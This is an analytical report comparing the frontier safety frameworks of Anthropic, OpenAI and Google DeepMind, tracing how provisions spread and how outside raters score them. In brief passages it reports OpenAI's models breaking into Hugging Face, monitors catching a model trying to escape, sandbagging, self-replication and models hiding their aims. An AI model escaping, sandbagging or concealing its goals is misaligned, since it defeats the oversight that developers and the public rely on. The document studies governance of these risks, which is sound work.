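| Capability and safeguards reports | Anthropic (October 2024), then OpenAI (April 2025) | Yes | Yes | None known | Strong |
| "Net new" test | Meta, then OpenAI (April 2025) | Yes, in part | Yes, with a different baseline | None known | Strong |
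| Embedded outside assessors | Anthropic, then OpenAI (both September 2026) | Yes | Yes | None known | Strong |
| Conditional thresholds | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) | In general terms | No | METR | Strong from METR, weak between the companies |
| Definition of a novice | Anthropic (by March 2025), then OpenAI (April 2025) | No | Yes | Possibly the same experts | Moderate |
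| Competitor clause | Anthropic (2023, widened October 2024), then Google DeepMind (February 2025) and OpenAI (April 2025) | No | Yes for OpenAI, no for Google DeepMind | The same competitive pressure | Moderate for OpenAI, weak for Google DeepMind |
| Strict safeguards as advice to the industry | Google DeepMind (February 2025), then Anthropic (February 2026) | No | Partly | The same competitive pressure | Moderate |
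| Separate legal framework | Anthropic (December 2025), then OpenAI (May 2026) | No | No | The law, in part | Moderate at best |
| AI research thresholds | OpenAI (2023, within autonomy), Google DeepMind (May 2024), Anthropic (by March 2025) | No | No | METR | Weak |
| Security levels | Google DeepMind (February 2025), Anthropic (2026) | RAND only | Yes, through RAND | RAND | Weak |
| Safety cases | Google DeepMind (2025), then OpenAI (late 2026) | No | Partly | Aviation and nuclear power | Weak |
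| Misalignment provisions | Google DeepMind (February 2025), OpenAI (April 2025), Anthropic (2026) | No | No | Earlier research | Weak |

In most of the cases with stronger evidence, an idea passed from Anthropic to OpenAI. The evidence is stronger partly because OpenAI acknowledges its sources more precisely than the others do. Similar footnotes from Google might strengthen some of the weaker cases.

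### What the others did not copy from OpenAI

Four of OpenAI's most distinctive ideas are missing from version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, as the table shows.

| OpenAI's feature | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard with four grades, before and after mitigations (2023 to 2025) | No grades | No grades; a model has reached a level or it hasn't |
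| Research Categories for risks that don't yet qualify for thresholds | No equivalent | No equivalent; the "exploratory" manipulation domain has a threshold |
| Five fixed tests for choosing which risks to track | Gives its criteria in each Risk Report | Analyses the main paths to severe harm, without a fixed list |
| Advisory group that leadership may bypass | Two named officers must approve | An internal body must approve; no rule on whether anyone can overrule it |

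OpenAI's scorecard appears to have influenced other companies. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, rates the capabilities it tracks as low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, its medium level describes a model that gives some help to someone who is already an expert, and its high level includes meaningful help for an expert making a novel threat. OpenAI's 2023 grades had almost the same definitions. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, is concerned about a model that could help someone with "only introductory biology experience" develop a biological weapon, and OpenAI's High grade had mentioned an introductory biology course. Neither company credits OpenAI in the passages METR quotes, but the wording is close enough to make a moderate case for influence. METR was still recording both passages in December 2025, eight months after OpenAI had abandoned the scorecard.

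Google had something like a Research Category before OpenAI did. It introduced its misalignment provisions as an exploratory approach in February 2025, and in version 3.0 it described the misalignment levels as illustrations without explicit rules for accepting risk. In April 2026 it replaced those levels with a Tracked Capability Level. OpenAI wrote that it might turn its Research Categories into Tracked Categories as they matured, but it hasn't published a framework that does so.

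The other companies have the least reason to openly copy OpenAI's power to decide without its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's rules clearly differ on this point. Google's may not differ in practice, because its framework mentions "escalation procedures" without describing them.

### Ideas that the companies abandoned

OpenAI's 2023 framework called for safety drills to rehearse for fast-moving emergencies. In 2025, OpenAI wrote in its change log that it would "deprioritize" the drills in favour of continuous testing of its safeguards. It kept a fast-track procedure that lets the Safety Advisory Group handle urgent reports.

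Testing safeguards can show whether a monitor notices a model trying to escape, while drills can show whether staff know who may shut the model down in the middle of the night and how long that takes. After its security incidents in 2026, OpenAI built a system that can cut off research workloads within seconds. Drills might have revealed the need for this system earlier, though nobody can know whether they would have prevented the incidents. Version 3.1 of Google's framework doesn't mention drills either.

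All three companies also dropped their separate thresholds for autonomous replication. Google's first framework had an autonomy domain, but its current one doesn't, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both demoted autonomous replication by April 2025. The idea of such a threshold probably reached all three through METR, which worked on tests for this ability in 2023.

OpenAI gave a different reason from Anthropic's, saying that its account of how replication would cause severe harm wasn't mature enough. The companies may have learned the same lesson separately, or the first to act may have made it easier for the others to follow. In either case, a company that removes a threshold attracts less criticism if its competitors have done the same.

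### The race to the top

Amodei offers one explanation for why good ideas spread. He founded Anthropic partly on the theory that a company can reduce the risk from the whole industry by setting an example. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices also attract talented people, so competitors have to match them to recruit. He calls this a "Race to the Top", which he distinguishes from a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

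Amodei's main evidence comes from recruiting. When candidates tell him they chose Anthropic because of a certain practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He doesn't name a practice that spread this way, so outsiders can't check the claim.

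The clearest example supporting his theory is from September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside assessors access similar to an employee's and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. That case passes all four tests. The White House accord that six companies signed at the end of the month called for similar steps, but it came too late to explain Altman's promise. However, OpenAI's agreements give assessors less access than Altman had promised.

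OpenAI's two reports also fit the theory, though recruiting probably wasn't the reason, since few engineers are likely to choose an employer for how it organizes its safety documents. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's staff read Anthropic's policy and found a useful idea in it. OpenAI said in general terms that its peers' updated frameworks were one reason it had a clearer idea of how to do this work.

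OpenAI and Google haven't adopted Anthropic's more demanding innovations in their frameworks. Neither promises regular reports like Anthropic's Risk Reports, or a public list of safety goals with dates, though such a list would be easy to copy. One of Anthropic's goals was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic kept the original goal online, so readers can compare it with the result.

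It may be too early to count this against Amodei. OpenAI hasn't published a new version of the Preparedness Framework since Anthropic introduced its Roadmap in February 2026, and Google's version 3.1 came out only two months later. OpenAI's rewrite will be a better test, because the company has had plenty of time to study Anthropic's reports.

Google's improvements fit the theory less well. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised the recommended security for misuse risks and added its lower thresholds. It added a note about this to its announcement from the previous September instead of issuing a press release. A company hoping to impress recruits or embarrass its competitors would probably have publicized the changes more.

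Mowshowitz, a commentator who often writes about AI safety, objects to the theory itself. He argues that Anthropic has to stay near the frontier to have much influence, so it encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety. He considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the safety gains justify encouraging the race for more powerful AI. He also suspects that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

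Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and adds in a footnote that a company can push others to improve without leading. This helps Mowshowitz's case because it weakens the reason to lead. But even if the race has drawbacks, it can still explain how some ideas spread.

### Forums and pledges

Industry bodies and international promises explain more of what the frameworks have in common. The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and by 2025 each had a framework. OpenAI lists the Forum among the bodies whose feedback it may use when assessing risks, and Google cites the Forum's reports.

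The Forum has described four features of risks that belong in a frontier safety framework. They closely match four of OpenAI's five tests:

| Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Heightened marginal risk | Net new |
| Severity and scale | Severe |
| Credibility | Plausible |
| Velocity and irreversibility | Instantaneous or irremediable |
| No equivalent | Measurable |

The Forum's list came out after OpenAI's version 2 and describes it. OpenAI may have influenced the Forum, or both lists may have come from the same discussions among members. Either way, OpenAI's tests are now part of the industry's shared account of what frameworks are for, although Anthropic and Google haven't copied them into their own frameworks.

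Unlike OpenAI, the Forum does not require a risk to be measurable, so it can include nuclear weapons in what it calls an emerging consensus, whereas OpenAI keeps them in a Research Category. The Forum also refers to economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, a tenth of OpenAI's floor.

Sixteen companies originally made the Seoul commitments, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published safety policies in December 2025. The commitments help explain why so many appeared, and why Google published version 2.0 of its framework just before the Paris summit, which was the deadline. They don't explain the first policies from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were published before the commitments.

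METR's comparison suggests that a pledge to publish a safety framework spreads the outline of a policy better than its most demanding parts. All twelve policies include protections for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Nine have capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. A company can fulfill such a pledge with weaker commitments than those of the companies that inspired it.

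### Law as a common source

Some of the same ideas now appear in laws. METR quotes California's SB 53, which calls for developers to describe thresholds that "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and the European Code of Practice, which calls for measurable tiers based on what models can do. Companies had already been using such thresholds voluntarily for about two years. Lawmakers probably took the idea from them and from METR, then required it of large developers.

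Law is the best explanation for the compliance frameworks and for the return of manipulation to OpenAI's list of risks. It may also explain some changes in Google's version 3.1. According to the post on that version, its clearer five-step process makes it easier to see how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations. But the California law and the European rules can't explain the features that spread in 2023 and 2024, before either took effect.

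Pledges and forums explain why so many similar policies exist, and law explains much of what the companies added from late 2025 onwards. The race to the top explains a few specific practices, including some of the most useful. Most of these practices passed from Anthropic to OpenAI.

### Whether weaker provisions spread too

Companies also copy or converge on provisions that require less of them. The Forum's survey found that all six of its members considered existing tools or other companies' models in some way. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model helps more than public research or existing tools do. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each allowed for weaker safeguards when other developers were less strict.

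Google's version of this idea has become looser. The Forum quoted an earlier text that allowed Google to lower its recommended security if its model was similar to widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In Google DeepMind's version 3.1, the comparison is with public models that have "weaker security applied". Google could now cite a badly protected public model as a reason to protect its own less, even if criminals had already used the public model in a deadly attack. The older wording ruled this out.

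Google and Anthropic have also turned some of their strictest safeguards into advice for the whole industry. In February 2025, Google said that certain protections should be "understood as recommendations for the industry collectively", and Anthropic did something similar a year later. Neither company promises to provide on its own the security it recommends for models that automate AI research. Google's earlier example showed that a company could publish a standard without committing to it, but Anthropic didn't credit Google, and the same competitive worry could have led both to this position.

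The idea of a separate legal framework may also have passed between the companies. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's as evidence that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it needs to. OpenAI then wrote a separate legal framework too.

These provisions can spread without a race to the top, because a company that adopts an exception gains flexibility immediately and few job candidates will turn down an employer over a clause about marginal risk. Each exception also makes the next one easier to justify, because a company can say that it would otherwise be the only one bound. The Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many models that each add a little risk together add a lot. But it argues that a fixed standard could hold back careful companies, and suggests that developers might promise to be as strict as the current baseline. That would be weaker than OpenAI's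 clause, which requires the company to remain stricter than the careless competitor.

Weaker provisions don't always spread from one company to another. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. So far neither OpenAI nor Google has done this. Google raised its recommended security two months later, and OpenAI still has its rule about halting development at Critical. Anthropic also replaced its old competitor clause with promises to delay in certain situations, which neither OpenAI nor Google has copied.

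OpenAI adopted Anthropic's pair of reports and a version of its competitor clause on the same day, six months after Anthropic's October 2024 policy. This timing gives little reason to think that companies adopt strict ideas faster than loose ones.

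## How outside evaluators rank the three frameworks

The two main ratings of AI companies' safety policies currently put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that applies established risk-management methods to AI, publishes one, and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit headed by Max Tegmark, publishes the other. In 2024 both placed Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI.

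Anthropic led OpenAI by only one percentage point in SaferAI's December 2025 rating, and a modest change in the weights would reverse their order.

### Reviews of the first frameworks

The earliest scores came before most frameworks existed. Ahead of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, companies described their safety policies for the British government. *AI Safety Policies*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, scored those statements against 42 recommended practices. Google DeepMind got 75 percent, although it hadn't yet published a policy on responsible scaling. The practices included things like how a company audits its training data, so a company could score high without a framework.

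SaferAI's *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which SaferAI sent to OpenAI for feedback, compares OpenAI's beta framework with Anthropic's first policy. It gives no scores but lists several ways in which OpenAI improved on Anthropic. For example, OpenAI planned to test its models each time effective computing power doubled, whereas Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase. SaferAI cited research showing that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase. A dangerous ability might therefore appear over a threefold increase or less, and a company that tested only after a fourfold increase would find it late.

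OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in April 2025, so this advantage lasted 16 months.

Other evaluators compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks without scoring them. *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework Praise and Recommendations* praised OpenAI for explaining the dangers more clearly than Anthropic. It said Anthropic's corporate style could leave policymakers thinking everything was under control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* judged both policies against its own criteria and concluded that such policies do more good than harm.

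The first detailed proposal for grading frameworks came from GovAI. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria, each with a grade from A to F:

- Credibility: would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?
- Robustness: does it allow for uncertainty?
- Feasibility: how hard are the commitments to meet?
- Compliance: how likely is the company to meet them?
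- Empowerment: do the people who carry out the framework have the power to do so?
- Transparency: can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them?
- External scrutiny: do third parties examine the framework?

Alaga and colleagues didn't grade any company. Their sample table gives invented grades to five unnamed frameworks. They suggested having outside experts fill in the rubric as a survey, discuss their grades in a workshop and then revise them, or having an auditor with access to confidential documents apply it. They admitted that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and that they hadn't weighted them by importance.

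A strict promise can score poorly on feasibility. Anthropic's old commitment to pause might have earned a good grade for credibility, but Karnofsky's account of why Anthropic dropped it suggests a poor grade for feasibility. Raters who take a company's promises at face value would miss this weakness.

### How SaferAI turns a policy into a percentage

SaferAI's method grew out of a disagreement with responsible scaling policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, its founder, Siméon Campos, wrote that the policies were a nice attempt at making specific commitments, but that he expected the approach to be harmful by default. He wanted companies to start from ordinary risk management, as other dangerous industries do.

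SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024 and a second set in July 2025. The fullest account of the method is by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, who scored twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups:

- Risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, and how it models the harm they could cause.
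- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company accepts, and which measurements trigger which safeguards.
- Risk treatment: the safeguards themselves, and how the company checks that they work.
- Risk governance: who decides, who can object, and what the public learns.

Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A company gets 0 if it doesn't mention a subject and 100 if its treatment is exemplary. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than an option ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, along with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement, so readers can see where they disagree.

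Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reprints part of the July 2025 scoring sheet, which shows how SaferAI calculated its scores. SaferAI asked whether each company had defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. OpenAI scored 50 percent for defining it in words, 10 percent for defining it at least partly in numbers, and 0 for giving both the severity and the probability as numbers. The average of these, 20 percent, makes up 80 percent of the risk tolerance score. The other 20 percent depends on how the company chose its tolerance, for which OpenAI got 0, so its risk tolerance score was 16 percent (0.8 × 20).

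Risk tolerance is worth 8.75 points out of 100, because it makes up 35 percent of a group that accounts for a quarter of the total. OpenAI earned 1.4 of those points, Anthropic 0.6 and Google DeepMind 0.3. None of the three had said much about how large a chance of disaster it would accept.

Stelling and colleagues gave these scores in December:

| Group | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 companies |
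|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% |

The evaluators graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP and version 2 of OpenAI's framework. They appear to have used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, since they credited the company with covering harmful manipulation.

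OpenAI had the highest scores of all twelve companies for identifying and analysing risks. SaferAI praised it for dividing autonomy into separate dangers, such as sandbagging and self-replication. SaferAI called these "tracked subcategories", but in OpenAI's framework they are Research Categories, which have no thresholds. OpenAI therefore got credit for naming these dangers even though it hadn't promised what it would do when a model became capable of causing them. It also got credit for publishing its criteria for choosing risks, although SaferAI noted that OpenAI hadn't explained why the excluded risks don't meet them. Persuasion is one example.

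Anthropic made up the difference on governance. For having an executive in charge of risk, SaferAI gave Anthropic 75 percent, based on its Responsible Scaling Officer, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind no credit. Google DeepMind's 12 percent for governance was its lowest score in any group, which fits how little it has published about its councils.

The scores are low partly because SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The AI companies could therefore improve a great deal just by learning from each other, but they would still fall far short of SaferAI's standard.

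SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company that sets a clear threshold scores well even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. This seriously limits the ratings' use for comparing the three companies, because much of their disagreement is about where to set thresholds.

### The AI Safety Index

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on much more than their safety frameworks. Its 37 indicators cover six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people), governance, and information sharing.

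The institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then gave grades from A+ to F, each grading only the areas they knew well. They could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked. The grade for an area is the average of the experts' grades. The overall grade is the average of the six areas, so a company's framework accounts for one sixth of its overall grade.

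| Area, July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition. A C+ is worth 2.3 on the American grading scale, and the institute seems to round scores down, so OpenAI missed a C+ this time by 0.02. The institute also calls the new score a C+ in one passage of its results, so the lower letter grade means little.

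The panel graded version 3.2 of Anthropic's RSP, version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's. One reviewer praised the definitions, thresholds and threat modelling in Anthropic's framework, and the panel also credited the framework's outside review procedures in its summary. Reviewers credited Google DeepMind for linking its thresholds to RAND's security levels. They criticised all three frameworks for rarely putting numbers on their thresholds and for providing little independent oversight.

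The institute's main request to OpenAI was to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also asked OpenAI to promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses a threshold, and to assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company. It wanted Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and make clear who can stop a deployment.

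Anthropic got its B- despite strong criticism. One reviewer thought its retreat from the pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute concluded that all three companies, and Meta, had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. OpenAI's case differs from Anthropic's, though, because OpenAI still has a rule about halting development at Critical, and the reviewers complained about its competitor clause, which it had added more than a year earlier.

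The evidence wasn't quite equal either. For Anthropic, the panel received both the RSP and the compliance framework written for regulators. The OpenAI column listed only the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had published its own legal document six days before the deadline. This probably helped Anthropic, because its compliance framework covers cyberattacks and its RSP has no threshold for them. By March 2026, the compliance framework also covered harmful manipulation.

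### Where the order holds and where it changes

The table gives the overall results from both raters. SaferAI's are percentages and the institute's are letter grades, so only the order is comparable.

| Rating | Frameworks graded | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, 2024 | Versions from before 2025 | C | D+ | D+, ahead of OpenAI |
| SaferAI, July 2025 | Versions published in 2025 | 35% | 33% | 20% |
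| AI Safety Index, July 2025 | Versions from the first half of 2025 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | RSP 2.2, OpenAI version 2, Google DeepMind version 3.0 | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Versions in force in late 2025 | C+ | C+ | C |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | RSP 3.2, OpenAI version 2, Google DeepMind version 3.1 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

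Anthropic ranks first throughout. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reported that Google DeepMind scored 1.55 in the first index, just ahead of OpenAI. By July 2025, Google DeepMind had fallen behind OpenAI on both ratings.

OpenAI replaced its beta framework with version 2 in April 2025, at about the same time that SaferAI changed what it graded. In 2024 SaferAI counted everything a company published, including research papers and system cards, but it now counts only the framework. Stelling and colleagues explain that a framework is a promise about the future, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. The change was bound to lower Google DeepMind's score, because the company publishes a lot of safety research but makes few firm commitments. Anthropic's score fell as well. OpenAI's move to second place is not evidence that version 2 was better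 than the beta, since the old and new scores measure different things.

The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had Anthropic ahead in every area. OpenAI has since passed Anthropic on risk assessment. Two reviewers singled out OpenAI for testing the broadest range of dangers, and the institute also credited its work with outside testers. Anthropic's lead in the overall grade has been fairly steady.

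Agreement between the two raters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute takes both its indicators for safety frameworks and its evidence from SaferAI, although its own panel assigns the grades. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in OpenAI's framework, the panel might well overlook it too.

### Changing the weights

SaferAI gives each of its four groups a weight of 25 percent, though nobody has shown that identifying risks matters exactly as much as governance. Readers can easily use its December scores to test whether the equal weights affect the ranking.

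OpenAI scores 6 points higher than Anthropic on risk identification and 7 points higher on analysis, but 3 points lower on treatment and 14 points lower on governance. With the four categories weighted equally, Anthropic leads by one point overall. Almost any reduction in the weight given to governance would put OpenAI ahead.

| Weights | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
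| 25% each | 34.3 | 33.3 | 20.5 | Anthropic |
| Governance 40%, others 20% | 37.2 | 33.6 | 18.8 | Anthropic |
| Treatment 40%, others 20% | 35.6 | 34.2 | 21.8 | Anthropic |
| Identification 40%, others 20% | 32.6 | 33.0 | 20.8 | OpenAI |
| Analysis 40%, others 20% | 31.6 | 32.2 | 20.6 | OpenAI |
| Governance 10%, others 30% | 31.3 | 32.9 | 22.2 | OpenAI |
| Governance 0%, others 33.3% | 29.3 | 32.7 | 23.3 | OpenAI |

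If the other three groups keep equal weights, the two companies tie when governance counts for about 19 percent. SaferAI published its scores as whole numbers, so each total in the table could be off by up to half a point. Rounding could therefore account for any gap of less than a point, but not for OpenAI's lead in the last two rows.

Someone who thinks a framework's main job is to identify dangerous abilities would give governance less weight, which would put OpenAI first. The opposite view seems at least as reasonable, because good thresholds achieve little if the chief executive can overrule everyone who applies them. SaferAI's figures suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI are about level, with different strengths.

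No set of weights can put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, which scores higher in all four groups. Google DeepMind can't pass Anthropic either, though the two have the same score on risk analysis.

The AI Safety Index ranking is also more stable. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in all six areas, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic only on risk assessment, by less than a letter grade, so that area would need nearly all the weight to change first place.

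### Raters of texts and raters of conduct

SaferAI grades only what a framework promises, so it accepts that its scores may be too high for a company that ignores a good policy and too low for one that does careful work its policy doesn't mention. It gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

A company can also score well by setting numerical limits, even if its conduct wouldn't justify the score. In July 2025, SaferAI gave xAI's draft framework 57 percent for defining its risk tolerance, compared with OpenAI's 16 percent, because xAI had stated more of its limits as numbers. xAI removed specific capability thresholds from the final version, and by December no company scored above 25 percent for risk tolerance.

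AI Lab Watch, a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, was mainly concerned with what companies do. Stein-Perlman (2025) scored them in several categories, and the three companies come out in a different order in each of these two:

| Category, July 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on incidents, risks and capabilities | 35% | 32% | 13% |
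| Planning for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon, when safety may be hard | 14% | 0% | 26% |

Stein-Perlman gave OpenAI no points for planning, even though planning is the stated purpose of its framework. The category assessed whether a company has a realistic plan for a difficult future, and a list of thresholds evidently earned little credit.

Meta's scores show the effect of this choice even more clearly. In December, SaferAI rated Meta above Google DeepMind, at 21 percent to 20, because Meta's text has more explicit threat scenarios and firmer promises about monitoring after release. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5, and the AI Safety Index also puts Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI's ratings are useful for comparing what the companies have committed to, but judging how careful a company actually is also requires looking at its research and tests.

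The AI Safety Index's panel considers lawsuits, outside testing, whistleblower policies and safety benchmark results, as well as the text of each framework. But the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, can't check most of what companies tell it and assumes that official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns businesses choosing a supplier that the grades don't certify how safely any individual model will perform.

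The institute stopped collecting evidence roughly five weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so its 2026 grades don't reflect that incident, the Critical rating for Astra or the pauses that followed.

### Ratings of policies that have since changed

SaferAI's December score for Anthropic covers RSP 2.2, which still contained the pause commitment. SaferAI thinks a framework should contain such a commitment, so version 3 would probably lose points on risk treatment. It could gain some on governance, because Anthropic has added outside reviews of its Risk Reports and given the Long-Term Benefit Trust a bigger role.

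OpenAI would rank first if Anthropic's score for treatment fell by more than 4 points, from 41 percent to below 37, and nothing else changed. A fall of the same size in any other group would have the same effect. According to Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the December figures show how the older texts compared and are not the current scores.

Raters will disagree about version 3 of Anthropic's framework for good reasons. Those who value fixed commitments will fault Anthropic for dropping its most important promise, while those who want a working system of risk management may prefer regular, externally checked reports on total risk to a promise that Anthropic expected to break. The experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel seem to have held both views. They gave Anthropic's framework a C in July 2025, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index*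 (2025), and a B- a year later, while asking Anthropic to reverse the change.

Anthropic revised its policy again after the panel graded it, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. OpenAI's grades are more up to date in that version 2 of its framework is still in force, but they will be out of date once OpenAI publishes the rewrite it announced in August.

OpenAI's framework did not change between July 2025 and July 2026, so changes in its ratings also give a rough idea of how much ratings vary for reasons other than the text. The panel raised OpenAI's grade from a C to a C+ over that year. Between July and December 2025, SaferAI raised OpenAI's risk identification score from 27 percent (Future of Life Institute, *Risk Identification*, 2025) to 32 percent and lowered its risk analysis score from 34 percent to 28. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving the total at 33 percent, but each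 was several times the size of Anthropic's lead.

SaferAI says that scoring involves judgment and that reasonable people could disagree, which is a good reason to ignore differences of one or two points.

### Close readings that give no score

The harshest assessment of OpenAI's framework, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), does not compare it with competitors' frameworks. The paper uses affordance theory, which studies what an object allows, encourages or forces people to do. A locked door, for instance, forces people to find a key, while a sign on an open door only asks them to stay out. The paper sorts the framework's provisions by how strongly they act on the company, using verbs such as *request*, *encourage*, *allow* and *demand*.

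The analysis reached three main findings about version 2:

- It requests that OpenAI evaluate a small minority of AI risks, but doesn't demand that it evaluate any. It also guarantees no money, time or independence for the work.
- It encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones alone, especially if other developers do so.
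- It requests, without demanding, that the board's Safety and Security Committee hold the chief executive to account.

The argument about the chief executive is strong, because version 2 gives one person, or a designee, the final decision. The first finding seems too strict. OpenAI uses mandatory language in several places, such as where it requires safeguards before releasing a High-capability model. OpenAI can rewrite the policy or fail to follow it, but so can any company with a voluntary policy, including Anthropic. If the test is whether a text can guarantee anything by itself, all three frameworks fail, so the test can't be used to rank them.

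Version 2 has no Medium level, so the criticism about Medium must refer to models below High. Its example, OpenAI's release of o1 despite a Medium rating for persuasion, dates from when OpenAI used the scorecard. The underlying complaint, that OpenAI tolerates too much risk just below its thresholds, is still worth taking seriously.

Stein-Perlman, who also scores companies, wrote the review that called version 2 "totally inadequate". His main worry is models that hide their aims. SaferAI checks only whether a safeguard is present, so its method can't assess that risk, and a framework could score well with SaferAI and still fail his test.

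Zvi Mowshowitz, who also reviewed version 2 of OpenAI's framework, reviewed version 3 of Anthropic's in two posts. One covers the promises Anthropic broke, which many people had relied on when making important decisions. In the other, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he judges the policy as if it were new. Separating the two questions avoids a problem with the scored ratings, where a single grade covers both the quality of the new text and the damage done by abandoning the old one.

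A less critical comparison, *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, covers the 2025 versions of the three policies and finds that they have similar "bones", which is true of their structure. Scores tend to exaggerate small differences between these policies, which all rely on thresholds that the companies set and test themselves.

### The raters' interests and the companies' replies

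None of the raters is neutral about AI. Tegmark publicly warned of a race to the bottom three months before the Future of Life Institute published its July 2025 grades. In December he told Fortune (2025) that companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely, and that his reviewers had found this "jarring". The index includes an indicator for whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company that disagrees with the call can lose credit for information sharing.

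The institute leaves the grading to outside experts, whom it chose partly for having no conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's defence over GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether her grades for OpenAI were unusual, or whether she graded OpenAI's framework at all. Publishing the grades without names would show how much the panel disagreed. SaferAI is much more open, because it publishes the reason for each score.

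SaferAI helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its framework, then ranked that framework third of twelve with 24 percent, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. It is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't affect the order of the three companies here. SaferAI's founder had also criticised responsible scaling policies before he rated them, which may explain why his organisation marks them against aviation and nuclear power instead of against each other.

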